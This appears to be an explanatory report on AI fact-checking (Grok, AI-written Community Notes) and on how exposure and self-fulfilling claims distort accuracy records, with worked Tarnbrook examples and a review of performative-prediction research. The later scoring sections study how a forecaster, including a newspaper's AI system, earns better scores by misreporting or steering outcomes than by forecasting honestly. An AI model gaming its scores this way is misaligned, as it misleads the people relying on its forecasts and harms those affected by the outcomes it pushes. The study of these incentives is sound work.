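Suppose public records settle 80 of every 100 Gazette claims, and the judge has only competing news reports for the other 20. If a 10-point rise in the Gazette's rating leads the judge to accept three more of those 20, the accuracy record rises by 3 points, so h is 0.3. If the record and lay trust have equal weight and g is 0.9, a one-point push to the rating grows to 2.5 points, compared with 1.8 if the ratings did not affect the verdicts.

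### Fact-checkers and Grok

In 2025, just over half of the fact-checking organisations in the International Fact-Checking Network survey had built AI tools into their work, and another 27.7% had tested them. Only 5.1% used no AI, down from 20% a year earlier. Research was the most common use, so AI tools may often influence what a fact-checker reads first. Few organisations want to let AI decide the verdict, and only 5.8% expect it to take the lead in their work within three years.

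Only 40% said they tell readers when AI played a significant part in a fact-check, although about half said the question did not apply to them. So a developer who imports published verdicts will often not know whether a model found the evidence.

Many people on X ask Grok to check claims instead of turning to fact-checkers. Renault and colleagues counted 1.56 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity, another AI assistant, between February and September 2025, according to Wack and Warren. On the posts that Renault's team had professional fact-checkers rate, Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, only slightly less often than the fact-checkers agreed with one another. *Asking Grok* (2026) puts Grok's agreement rate at about 54%, citing the same team.

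On either figure, Grok agreed with the professionals nearly as well as they agreed with each other. But different fact-checkers may make different mistakes, while Grok could repeat the same mistake about a source in thousands of answers. Its verdicts are also hard to trace. In Wack and Warren's data from early 2026, only 30.4% of its answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave no evidence.

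### AI-written Community Notes

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems write Community Notes, but only people can rate them. A note appears under a post if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe the Community Writer, the largest AI writer, which their own company runs. In four weeks of June 2026, it produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those displayed. Of the posts with a displayed note, 42% had notes only from AI writers.

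The AI notes do well with raters, though they are hard to compare with human notes. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a think-tank study of data from September 2025 to March 2026, found that 18.0% of AI notes were rated well enough to be displayed, compared with 8.9% of human notes. But AI systems and people mostly wrote about different posts, and some posts are easier to correct than others.

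Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X displayed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human notes, but the human notes usually came first and so had more time to collect ratings. Among raters who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had slightly higher helpfulness scores (0.21 against 0.18).

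Raters may find a note helpful even if it is inaccurate. On posts with both AI and human notes, Li and Bakker's raters used tags to praise the sources of 58.2% of AI notes and 51.2% of human ones, on average. When they had criticisms, they tagged AI and human notes as "incorrect" about equally often (24.0% and 22.6%). The AI notes' advantage seems to have come more from sourcing and tone than from accuracy. Raters may also not approve a correction even if it is accurate and neutrally worded, as the builder of an AI writer for election rumours reports in Agents of Influence's *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*.

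The AI writer also cited different sources from human writers. It cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes, compared with 1.6% of human notes, and posts on X in 4.2%, compared with 18.7%. Citing Reuters instead of another post is probably an improvement. But *Who Checks the Checkers?* (Kangur, Chakraborty and Sharma, 2024) found that raters' views of a note depended significantly on the factuality rating of the source it cited. The developers of the Community Writer trained its main model on what raters had found helpful, much as *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* had proposed. The model could therefore learn that raters approve of notes citing famous sources, even for a story that the Gazette covered better, though none of these studies tests whether it has.

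Human raters increasingly start from an AI system's account of the facts. On posts where both the Community Writer and someone else proposed a note, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time. Miller and colleagues think people often leave an AI note as the only one because they are satisfied with it. They may be right, but those raters also had no competing note to compare it with. X has gone further by testing Collaborative Notes, in which AI writes the first draft and people rate it and suggest changes, according to Social Media Today's *X Tests Collaborative AI-Powered Community Notes*.

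### What models already think of outlets

A model can favour an outlet even if nobody has given that outlet a trust rating. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, tested this with vision-language models, which read images as well as text. They made screenshots of news articles, changed only the newspaper's name at the top, and asked the models whether the news source was credible and trustworthy. They compared how strongly the models leaned towards "yes" or "no" for each name.

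In the model studied most closely, the ranking of eight outlets correlated at 0.88 with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings. With so few outlets, the 95% interval runs from 0.26 to 1.00, so the true agreement could be much weaker. The Daily Mail was an exception, as the model leaned towards trusting it and ranked it above the Daily Mirror, while Media Bias/Fact Check gives it a low rating, below the Mirror's.

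Liao and Cao also wrote two versions of each article with the same facts. One named its sources and cited public records, and the other relied on anonymous sources and sensational wording. The model still favoured "yes" by about five to one for the badly sourced version when it carried the name of a high-reputation outlet, and "no" by nearly three to one for the well-sourced version when it carried a low-reputation name. Overall, the outlet mattered about 1.8 times as much as the evidence. The same model could tell the two versions apart, because it answered correctly from the text when asked whether an article cited specific sources. The outlet outweighed the evidence in five of the seven models tested.

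These results may overstate the problem for fact-checking. The question was about the news source, so the outlet's name was relevant to the answer. A judge deciding what the town hall repairs cost is answering a different question, for which the outlet's name might matter less.

A fixed opinion also differs from a feedback loop. If a model always overrates the Daily Mail, its verdicts may favour the newspaper, but this bias does not grow when an assistant cites the newspaper more. The bias adds to h only when developers train a new model on text that reflects the extra exposure.

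Some researchers want to deliberately give models information about outlets. *MEDIAREF* (Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum, 2026) studies automated background checks, which are short reports on an outlet's ownership, political leaning and past accuracy. A fact-checking system could read one before deciding how much to trust an article. The researchers collected 21,921 web documents about 200 outlets and had eight language models write reports with and without those documents.

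The reports matched only 24% to 30% of the facts in Media Bias/Fact Check's own reports, and got about 5% to 11% wrong by that standard. The documents helped only a little. With them, GPT-5 mini's matches rose from 24.8% to 27.8%, and its errors rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. Some of the unmatched material may still have been true and useful, since Media Bias/Fact Check's reports don't include everything worth knowing.

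Even a perfect background check on the outlet being judged would be risky. If the judge reads that the Gazette has a good record before ruling on a Gazette story, last year's verdicts will influence this year's. A developer could still check the other outlets that supply evidence, but their reputations would then affect the verdict too.

### Breaking the circle

One safeguard is to hide the source's name from the judge. The closest thing to a test of this comes from Liao and Cao, who told their model to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet, which reduced the outlet's effect by 89%. But they also cite a study of twelve language models whose preferences for certain sources persisted despite such instructions, so removing the name is safer than asking the model to ignore it.

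The developer has to remove every sign of the publisher, including the web address, because in four of the seven models the address alone outweighed the evidence. A judge that can search the web may also find the original story and see who published it, so the developer would have to keep the Gazette's story and obvious copies out of the search results. The judge still needs to know where the other evidence came from, since an invoice from the council is stronger evidence than a rumour about one.

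Requiring primary records, such as that invoice, means fewer claims depend on trust in news reports. In the Tarnbrook example, if records settled 95 of every 100 claims instead of 80, and the judge treated the rest as before, h would fall from 0.3 to 0.075. A one-point push would then grow to about 2 points instead of 2.5. Forethought proposes checking factual claims against primary sources but has not measured the effect. The Community Writer applies a similar rule to some images. If a note says a picture is old, the cited page must show exactly the same picture. Miller and colleagues do not report how much this rule improves accuracy.

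Many claims have no such record, or none that an AI system can easily find. Agents of Influence makes this point about election rumours, which are often about events that have just happened. Dropping these claims would keep circular verdicts out of the accuracy record, but the record would no longer cover breaking news, where newspapers may make more mistakes.

A developer can also save the evidence before the assistant starts answering questions about a story, so that later citations cannot change what the judge reads. The MediaRef collection works partly like this, because every model gets the same stored documents. But the researchers took some of the documents from the top ten Google results for each query, so an outlet's earlier prominence could already have affected which documents were included. Nichols and colleagues tested the quality of the background checks, but did not test whether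 stored evidence makes verdicts depend less on exposure.

Using judges from different developers has had more testing. Wack and Warren had Perplexity's model judge a sample of posts that Grok had already judged. When Perplexity's model could reach a verdict, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones, a chance-corrected agreement (kappa) of about 0.64. Grok's verdicts were therefore not random, but two models can agree because they rely on the same websites.

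Suppose each of three judges wrongly rejects 8% of true claims from little-known papers. If their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote wrongly rejects only 1.8%. If all three make the same mistakes because they use the same search engine, the vote still wrongly rejects 8%. Li and Bakker's AI writer used models from two developers, but Grok did the searching and GPT-5 mini wrote from Grok's results. A second developer's model is most useful if it also does its own search.

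Variety can also disappear in practice. Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* links to a report that eight AI bots write half of X's Community Notes.

The most direct way to test the judge is to have people review a random sample of its verdicts. In the study by Bosse and colleagues, the forecaster found four errors in 100 AI verdicts this way. Detecting a bias against obscure papers takes a larger sample. If the judge rejects 8% of true claims from little-known papers and 2% from prominent ones, people would have to check about 200 true claims from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 13 minutes per claim, that would take almost 90 hours. Reviewers should reach their own decision before they see the model's verdict or links, or they may repeat its mistakes.

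### The case for checking everything

AI checking could still make a source's accuracy record depend less on how prominent the source is. Forethought roughly estimates that assessing a social media post and drafting a note costs between 1 and 10 cents. At that price, checking all 12,000 statements that the Gazette prints in a year would cost $120 to $1,200. Checking them by hand would take 2,600 hours, far more than fact-checkers could spare for one local paper. If the AI system checked every statement, the Gazette's prominence could not affect which ones it checked.

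It would also give verdicts on true claims, which fact-checkers rarely publish. In Wack and Warren's sample of posts that people had asked Grok about, 84.4% had no Community Note of any kind, and only 3.3% had one on display.

This could be a good trade even if the judge is biased. In the earlier example of selective fact-checking, the share of "false" verdicts rose by 17 percentage points when the Gazette became prominent, although its accuracy had not changed. A judge that wrongly rejects 8% of true claims from obscure papers and 2% from prominent ones would change the Gazette's score by only about 6 points. However, the biased judge would make the Gazette look better as it became better known, which strengthens the feedback loop, whereas the extra scrutiny made it look worse, which weakens the loop.

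AI could check far more posts than people can, but X uses it on only some of them. The Community Writer starts with posts that users have questioned, then skips those that seem unlikely to earn a displayed note. In June 2026 it kept only 17.1% of the posts in its largest feed. The model that selects posts uses a post's views, its author's follower count and the number of notes the author has received before. Skipping posts saves raters' time, because a note needs about ten ratings to be displayed. But this selection lets exposure and past findings influence what gets checked, as in the urn model of policing. To avoid this, a developer building an accuracy record would have to run the AI judge on a newspaper's whole archive or on a random sample of it.

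People could then correct the judge's overall result by checking a random sample of its verdicts:

corrected accuracy = accuracy according to the AI + (human accuracy figure − AI accuracy figure, both for the sample).

Suppose an AI judge rates 87.4% of the Gazette's 12,000 statements as true. People check 400 of them at random and rate 95% as true, while the judge rated 87.4% of the same 400 as true. The judge's figure for the sample was 7.6 percentage points too low, so we add 7.6 points to its figure for all 12,000 statements. The corrected accuracy is 95%, with a typical chance error of 1.3 percentage points.

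Using only the 400 human verdicts would give a smaller chance error, 1.1 points. The AI judge gets 7.6% of the statements wrong, while the Gazette gets only 5% wrong, so correcting the judge adds more noise than its extra verdicts remove. If the judge wrongly rejected only 2% of true statements, the chance error of the method that uses it would fall to 0.7 points. For a careful newspaper and a mediocre judge, it is better to use the earlier method, in which the AI only flags doubtful statements and people make the final judgments.

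## Claims that become true or false because they spread

A newspaper's accuracy record can depend on how many people read its claims, even if a developer checks every statement correctly, because some claims affect whether they come true. If enough people read that a bank is about to fail and withdraw their money, the bank may fail, and an honest checker has to mark the claim as true.

### Bank runs and heeded warnings

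The term "self-fulfilling prophecy" comes from sociology. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) described an invented American bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, the queue alarms other depositors, and within two days the bank has failed. Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a claim that is false at first but leads people to act in a way that makes it true. Afterwards, he points out, the people who made the claim can cite the failure as proof that they were right. An accuracy record would also credit them with a correct claim.

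Merton's main concern was racial discrimination. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. Exclusion left many of those workers with few other ways to find work, so some did break strikes, and the unionists took this as confirmation. As evidence that exclusion caused the strikebreaking, Merton noted that strikebreaking almost disappeared in industries where the unions let Black workers in.

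In a footnote, Merton calls the opposite case the "suicidal prophecy". Suppose a health agency warns that hospitals will run out of intensive care beds in three weeks. People stay at home, infections fall, and the hospitals cope. The forecast was wrong, but that may have been because people believed it. *Performative paternalism* describes this problem with COVID-19 models. A model that greatly overestimates the need for beds looks like a bad model, but its predictions may have prompted the precautions that kept the beds empty.

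It is hard to show that a warning changed the course of a particular epidemic, because nobody can see what would have happened without it. *The Effect of Risk Perception on the 2009 H1N1 Pandemic Influenza Dynamics* tries to do so for swine flu in Italy. Cases of flu-like illness grew slowly until the 42nd week of 2009, when their growth rate changed suddenly. Standard epidemic models could hardly reproduce this pattern, but a model in which frightened people changed their behaviour could. Purchases of antiviral drugs gave this explanation some support, but others may also fit.

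Other scholars have rediscovered the idea under different names. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) lists "bootstrapped induction" and the philosopher Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect" among them. Merton's definition is too narrow for an accuracy record because it requires the claim to be false at the start. A rumour that raises a weak bank's chance of failing from 30% to 60% also distorts the record, even though the bank might have failed anyway. Self-altering claims include such cases.

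### Changing the outcome or only how people see it

Spreading a claim can change what happens, or it can change only how people describe what happened. Mertens (2024), in *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, illustrates the difference with a patient who has a hernia that causes heartburn. The doctor gives the patient a sugar pill and says it will make them better. In one version, the hernia disappears. In the other, the hernia and the acid reflux remain, but the patient no longer minds them. The doctor's prediction comes true in both versions, but the patient's body changes only in the first.

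Suppose a newspaper, the Gazette, predicts that Tarnbrook's high street will "decline", and an AI assistant repeats this for a year. Shoppers may then stay away, causing shops to close. Or the same number of shops may stay open while residents come to see the street as run-down. A checker who asks residents whether the street has declined would mark the prediction correct in either case. A rule set in advance, such as "at least five more empty shops on 1 June than a year earlier", would prevent that error in the second case. It would not remove the assistant's influence in the first, because the shops really did close.

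Mertens lists four conditions for a self-fulfilling prediction: someone finds it credible, someone acts on it, that action can affect the outcome, and the predicted outcome occurs. An assistant's citations can help meet the first condition. People may believe a claim because it comes from an authority, because others believe it, or because it appears on a screen and they have no reason to question it. But even a widely believed claim doesn't affect the outcome if nobody acts on it.

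Mertens also includes predictions that change how an outcome comes about but not the outcome itself. Doctors might withdraw life support because they expect a coma patient to die, when the patient would have died anyway. That prediction was right on its merits. If the patient would have recovered, the prediction was a mistake that came true only because the doctors acted on it. The records look the same in both cases, so no one can detect the mistake and learn from it.

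### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

Let p be the probability that a source publishes, and let f(p) be the event's true probability once people have reacted. The forecast is accurate if

f(p) = p.

A value of p that satisfies this is called a fixed point.

Suppose an invented bank, Tarnbrook Savings, has a 10% chance of failing this year if nobody predicts its failure, and a forecast changes that to

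f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8ep,

where e is the forecast's exposure, from 0 (nobody sees it) to 1 (everyone does). The 0.8 covers everything that happens between reading and failure, including how many readers believe the forecast, how many withdraw their money, and how badly the bank needs it. If everyone sees a forecast of 10%, the true probability rises to 18%, so the forecast was too low. A forecast of 50% gives 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, so 50% is the fixed point.

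The formula combines the state of the bank, which sets the 0.1, with the effect of the forecast. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) similarly treats releasing a prediction as an intervention that helps cause the outcome. It gives the example of the property website Zillow, whose price estimates affect what houses sell for.

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this effect made accurate economic forecasts generally impossible. *Performative Prediction* (2023) explains his reasoning. A forecast published with enough authority changes what people do, which changes the outcome it was meant to predict. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani in one paper and Herbert Simon in another replied that a forecast can be accurate if it allows for people's reaction to it.

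For a single probability, a forecast of 0 is either correct or too low, and a forecast of 1 is either correct or too high, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. If f is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, then f(p) − p can't go from positive to negative without passing through zero, where the forecast is accurate. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon used more general theorems from topology, which also rely on continuity.

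Without continuity, the argument can fail. Suppose Tarnbrook's council puts up flood barriers only if the Gazette's forecast of a flood is above 50%. The chance of a flood is 70% without the barriers and 20% with them. Any forecast above 50% therefore lowers the chance to 20%, and any other forecast leaves it at 70%, so no number the Gazette can print is accurate. Thresholds like this are common. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives the example of school counsellors who offer extra help to students whose predicted results fall below a cutoff.

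A forecaster can get around the problem by choosing between two forecasts at random. If the Gazette prints 50% on about 61% of occasions and 51% on the rest, its average forecast is 50.4%, and floods follow 50.4% of the time. But the forecasts look accurate only if readers treat 50% and 51% as the same, because a flood follows 70% of the 50% forecasts and only 20% of the 51% ones.

### Performative prediction

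The 1954 papers proved that accurate forecasts exist but did not show how to find them. In 2020, the machine learning researchers Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt returned to the problem with a framework called performative prediction. In this framework, the data depend on the model because people react to it, whereas most machine learning assumes that the data stay the same whatever the model predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the process as a cycle in which developers fit a model, release it, and find that the data have changed.

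For Tarnbrook Savings at full exposure, a forecaster might start with 10%, observe that similar banks then fail 18% of the time, and publish 18% next. The failure rate then rises to 24.4%, then to 29.5%, and so on towards 50%. At 50%, the forecast matches the failure rate, so the forecaster has no reason to change it. Such a model is called performatively stable, because no other model would do better on the data it has produced. But other models would have produced different data. A model is performatively optimal if it has the smallest error when each model is measured on the data it produces itself.

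Until recently, researchers could guarantee that a forecaster would reach a stable model only if outcomes responded smoothly to predictions, a condition the flood barriers don't meet. Perdomo's 2025 paper removes that condition for models that affect outcomes but not their own inputs. He uses algorithms that keep a forecaster's average errors small even against an opponent who sees each forecast and then picks the outcome, so they also work when the outcome depends on how the public reacts. The forecaster stores the rule the algorithm used in each round and picks one of these rules at random for every new forecast. The average error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of rounds, so 100 times as many rounds cut it to a tenth.

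This is a strong result, but it would be hard to apply to newspaper claims. It assumes that people react to a given forecast the same way every time, and few newspapers make thousands of forecasts about similar banks. Changing how many people see the forecasts also changes f. If an assistant shows forecasts about Tarnbrook Savings to half the public, the fixed point is about 17%. If the assistant then shows them to everyone, a forecast of 17% leads to a failure rate of 23%, so a forecaster who had learned to forecast 17% is no longer accurate.

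Perdomo also shows that an accurate forecast of this kind can be worthless. In his example, the event's probability is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50% and one point below any higher forecast. A forecaster who alternates at random between 50% and slightly more will be right on average, but with an average squared error of about 0.25, as bad as guessing with a coin. Always forecasting 0% would cut the error to 0.01, because the event would then almost never happen. That forecaster would score better by steering events, which is one reason self-altering claims need different scoring.

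### What exposure does to the record

Suppose a source always says that Tarnbrook Savings "will fail", which amounts to p = 1. Another source always says that an epidemic will fill the hospitals. Without a warning, the epidemic has a 90% chance of doing so, but precautions reduce this to

f(p) = 0.9 − 0.8ep.

The table shows how often each claim turns out correct and gives the fixed point, which is the forecast that would have been accurate at that level of exposure.

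| Exposure (e) | "The bank will fail" is correct | Fixed point for the bank | "The hospitals will fill" is correct | Fixed point for the hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 17% | 50% | 64% |
| 1 | 90% | 50% | 10% | 50% |

The alarmist source that wrongly predicts the bank will fail gets a better record as more people hear it. If an assistant cites sources with good records more often, more people hear the alarmist and more banks fail. Those failures also damage its rivals' records. A little-known paper that says the bank "will not fail" is right 90% of the time when nobody hears the alarmist, but only 10% of the time when everyone does.

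A sound warning about an epidemic can become false because people act on it. The source's record gets worse as more people take precautions, and a rating tied to that record would lead the assistant to cite the source less before the next epidemic. If the warning stopped the epidemic, a source that had told everyone not to worry would have the better record.

The fixed point also does not show which warning was sound. At full exposure, it is 50% for both the bank and the hospitals, although the bank was basically healthy and the hospitals were in serious danger.

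The effect on the feedback loop can be large. In the earlier example of a strong loop, each extra point of rating brought 2.25 more citations of the source per 100 answers about the bank. The claim about the bank would then be correct 1.8 percentage points more often. If the source made only claims of this kind, h, the record's response to exposure, would be 1.8. With equal weights on the record and lay trust, the combined gain would be 1.35, and the rating would climb until something stopped it. If such claims made up a tenth of the source's record and exposure did not affect the rest, h would be 0.18, and a one-point push to the rating would grow to 2.2 points, compared with 1.8 points if h were zero.

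Random audits don't reduce this effect, and neither do better judges, since the verdicts are already correct. The usual requirement for an anchor doesn't help much either, because it allows the anchor to respond to exposure through changes in what a source gets right. The alarmist does get more right, although it knows no more about banks than it did when it was wrong nine times out of ten.

### Evidence from banks, elections and credit ratings

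The closest real case to Merton's story is the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank on 10 March 2023. *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (Cookson, Fox and colleagues, 2023) measured how much people had discussed different American banks on Twitter before the run. During the run, the most-discussed third of banks lost 6.6 percentage points more of their stock market value than the others. Losses on the banks' investments and their share of uninsured deposits did not explain the gap. Banks that were discussed more also had larger withdrawals of uninsured deposits that quarter.

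The timing fits too. In a summary for The Conversation, the researchers say tweets using the bank's stock ticker, SIVB, jumped at about 9 a.m. on 9 March, as its share price was falling fast. Tweets using the bank's name increased about two and a half hours later, so investors were discussing the trouble before the general public was.

These figures do not show how many withdrawals the tweets caused. Investors may have tweeted because the price was falling, and banks discussed on Twitter may have customers who are quicker to move their money. Measuring exposure before the run partly solves this problem, since the run could not have caused the earlier tweets. A lower share price is also much less serious than a failure. Unlike Merton's bank, Silicon Valley Bank had real problems. American Banker's *Twitter helped kill Silicon Valley Bank. Are other banks at risk?* lists bond losses from rising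 interest rates, poor management and slow supervisors among the causes, and describes disagreement among observers over how much social media added. Cookson and colleagues find that social media amplified weaknesses in banks' finances, so the 0.8 in the formula should probably be larger for a weak bank than for a strong one.

Election forecasts, the subject of Simon's 1954 paper, could make themselves either true or false. Some voters may join the side they expect to win, and others may rally to the underdog. Perdomo says that election predictions influence turnout but does not estimate by how much. A rough example suggests that the effect on turnout would have to be lopsided to change the winner. Suppose 52,000 people support one candidate and 48,000 support another, and a forecast says that the first is almost certain to win. If 10% of each side stays at home, the favourite still wins.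 If 10% of the favourite's supporters and only 1% of the rival's stay at home, the favourite loses by 720 votes. In a closer race, a much smaller difference would be enough.

Credit ratings can be self-fulfilling because a company with a low rating pays more to borrow, and higher payments make default more likely. Gustavo Manso modelled this feedback in a 2013 paper. The paper is theoretical, so it explains how a downgrade can contribute to a default but not how often that happens.

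Such feedback can make two different ratings accurate. Suppose lenders charge low interest to companies whose forecast risk of default is 10% or less, and high interest to the rest. Each company in a group has a 5% risk of default at low interest and a 30% risk at high interest. A rating agency would be right whether it forecast 5% or 30%. Its accuracy record would look equally good either way, but six times as many companies would default under the 30% forecast.

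### Predictions that decide who gets treatment

Medicine has the clearest analysis of how a prediction can stay accurate while doing harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give fewer patients radiotherapy near the end of life, because of its side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it would have helped.

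An invented example shows what happens to the model's accuracy. Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. With treatment, 60% of the first group and 40% of the second survive six months. When the centre stops treating the second group, its survival falls to 20%. Researchers often judge such models by the AUC, which is the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, so the model looks better even though more patients have died.

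A model's AUC can also fall because the model helps patients. If it identifies high-risk patients and doctors then treat them successfully, those patients' outcomes start to resemble everyone else's. A hospital that watched only the AUC might withdraw a model that was saving lives. van Amsterdam and colleagues also consider calibration, which means that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. In their simple setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after the hospital starts using it either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only for patients whose outcomes were unaffected by the change.

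These results come from mathematics and simulations that cover only two groups of patients and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. In the simulations, harmful models appeared without extreme treatment effects, and the AUC of some rose by more than 0.1 after the hospital started using them. The simulations do not measure how many hospitals use such a model.

Some evidence about doctors' predictions comes from real patients. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) studied 2,391 people who were unconscious after doctors had restarted their hearts, in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*. Of these, 1,431 died after doctors withdrew or limited life support, or from organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Groups of three or four specialists reviewed each death and estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital if full treatment had continued.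 In 63.8% of cases, at least one specialist put the chance at 1% or more.

That headline figure probably makes the problem look larger than it is, because a case counted if even one specialist in the group was optimistic. All the specialists agreed on a chance of at least 1% in only 15.9% of cases, and on a chance of at least 10% in 18 cases, or 1.3%. They were also estimating something nobody could observe, they knew the patients had died, and all the patients came from one centre. Still, in some cases the prediction may have caused the death that seemed to confirm it. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* makes the same point about a coma patient whose family agrees to end treatment. The decision can be entirely reasonable, but nobody will find out if the prognosis was wrong.

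### Claims that exposure can hardly change

Most of what a newspaper prints is about things that have already happened. If the Gazette reports that the council approved a car park last Tuesday, the number of people who read the story has no effect on whether it is true. How widely it spreads can still affect whether someone checks it, or which evidence the checker finds.

Spreading some forecasts has almost no effect on whether they come true. Merton's example was Halley's comet, which returns whatever astronomers predict. *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics* puts weather forecasts in the same group, because people's reactions have no measurable effect on the weather. But a traffic forecast can become false if enough drivers respond by avoiding the road where it predicts a jam.

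The grammar of a claim doesn't reliably show whether spreading it can change its truth. The present-tense claim "the bank is insolvent" can start a run just as well as "the bank will fail". The question from 1 July 2026 about Britain's economic growth in the second quarter looks like a forecast, and the official estimate was still six weeks away. But the quarter had ended the day before, so people could no longer change how much the economy had grown.

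A developer could therefore check that no one who reads the claim can still affect the outcome. The story about the swimming pool reopening by 1 June fails this check, since the council might hurry after seeing it. If 95% of the Gazette's checked claims are about settled events and the other 5% behave like the claim about the bank, going from no exposure to full exposure would raise its record by 4 points. For a source that mostly issues warnings about banks, epidemics or elections, the change could be many times larger.

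## Scoring claims that affect their own outcome

A developer who scores claims that affect their own outcome the same way as other forecasts will reward the sources that influence events the most. Researchers have proposed several other ways to score these claims, but each works only under certain conditions, and one involves withholding some warnings from the public.

### Why ordinary scores reward pushing the outcome

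In the earlier example, a forecast p that everyone sees changes Tarnbrook Savings' chance of failing to 0.1 + 0.8p, and 50% is the only accurate forecast. Its expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.25. If a source says the bank will certainly fail, it is wrong only 10% of the time and gets 0.10. Saying that the bank certainly won't fail also gets 0.10. In general, the expected score is

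0.10 + 0.6p(1 − p),

which is highest when p is 0.5. The accurate forecast therefore gets the worst possible score.

This happens because the forecaster can now also change the part of the Brier score that measures how unpredictable the event is. A forecast of 100% adds 0.01 for the gap between the forecast and the true probability, but it cuts the unpredictability part from 0.25 to 0.09 because it raises the probability of the bank's failure to 90%. A forecast of 0% would get the same score if it made the bank's survival equally likely.

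Changing the scoring formula would not remove the problem. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models a forecast that pulls the true probability part of the way towards itself. Under every strictly proper scoring rule, the forecaster can improve their expected score by misreporting, unless the event was already certain, impossible or exactly 50% likely. Suppose a shop has a 30% chance of closing, and a forecast pulls that chance a quarter of the way towards itself. By Chan's formula, the forecast with the best expected Brier score is 20%, which lowers the shop's chance of closing to 27.5%.

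Chan then adds audits, which impose a cost that grows with the size of the misreport. If the expected cost is twice the squared misreport, the best forecast for the shop moves to 28%. Larger costs bring it closer to 30%, but no finite cost makes it reach 30%. Paying the forecaster a fixed amount minus only the audit cost does, because influencing the outcome then earns nothing.

A newspaper's rating could work the same way. It would not rise when such a forecast came true, but would fall if an audit found that the forecast went beyond the reporters' evidence. But, as Chan points out, the auditor needs some idea of the true probability, and a false forecast can look as plausible as an honest one. It is also unclear how to impose an audit cost on an algorithm.

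Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use the fixed point as their standard of honesty. They show that under fairly mild assumptions the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point. If each percentage point added to the forecast moves the true probability by only 0.2 points, the forecast with the best Brier score can still be as much as 10 percentage points off.

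For yes-or-no questions, some scoring rules can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as desired, provided there is a known limit on the forecaster's influence. But these rules make the stakes extremely uneven. A human expert might have millions of dollars at stake near a probability of two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. Every rule this accurate provably has the same defect. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors.

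They also simulated 948 random cases with five outcomes, using a scoring rule equivalent to the Brier score. The straight-line distance between the forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.100, which is like overstating one outcome by 7 percentage points and understating another by 7. These were simple artificial cases, so the figure does not show how large real forecasters' errors would be.

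Even accuracy may not be enough when a forecast affects its own outcome. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI system predicts a bank run, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if published. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected Brier score, 0.09, so the score gives the newspaper no reason to prefer the one that makes a bank run unlikely.

### Forecasts that state a condition

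One way to restore an accurate answer is to forecast what will happen under each possible response. In the flood example, where no single number was accurate, the Gazette could print a 70% chance of a flood without the barriers and a 20% chance with them. Both numbers are correct whatever the council does.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows when this is possible. If a developer knows only which factors can affect which others, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist only if the stated conditions cover every way the forecast can affect the outcome. For example, stating whether the barriers are up is not enough if residents also put out sandbags after reading the Gazette.

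Conditional forecasts are harder to score when they can influence which condition occurs. Here is a Tarnbrook version of an example that Othman and Sandholm published in 2010. The council will hire whichever of two contractors seems more likely to finish the swimming pool on time. The first has a 50% chance and the second has a 25% chance. If the Gazette reports both honestly, the council hires the first, and the Gazette's expected Brier score is 0.25. If the Gazette instead gives the first contractor only a 20% chance, the council hires the second, who is less likely to finish on time, and the Gazette's expected score improves to about 0.19. Nobody can test the false forecast about the first contractor, because the council didn't hire them.

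Every condition must have some chance of occurring, whatever the forecast, so the council would have to hire the apparently worse contractor now and then. Boeken and colleagues prove that this is not enough with ordinary scores. The developer could also divide each score by the probability of the condition that occurred, as in the earlier correction for unequal checking. If the council picked the apparently worse contractor one time in 20, each of those cases would count 20 times. Deliberately choosing the apparently worse option is hard to justify when the stakes are high, such as when a council would have to leave flood barriers down to test a newspaper's forecast.

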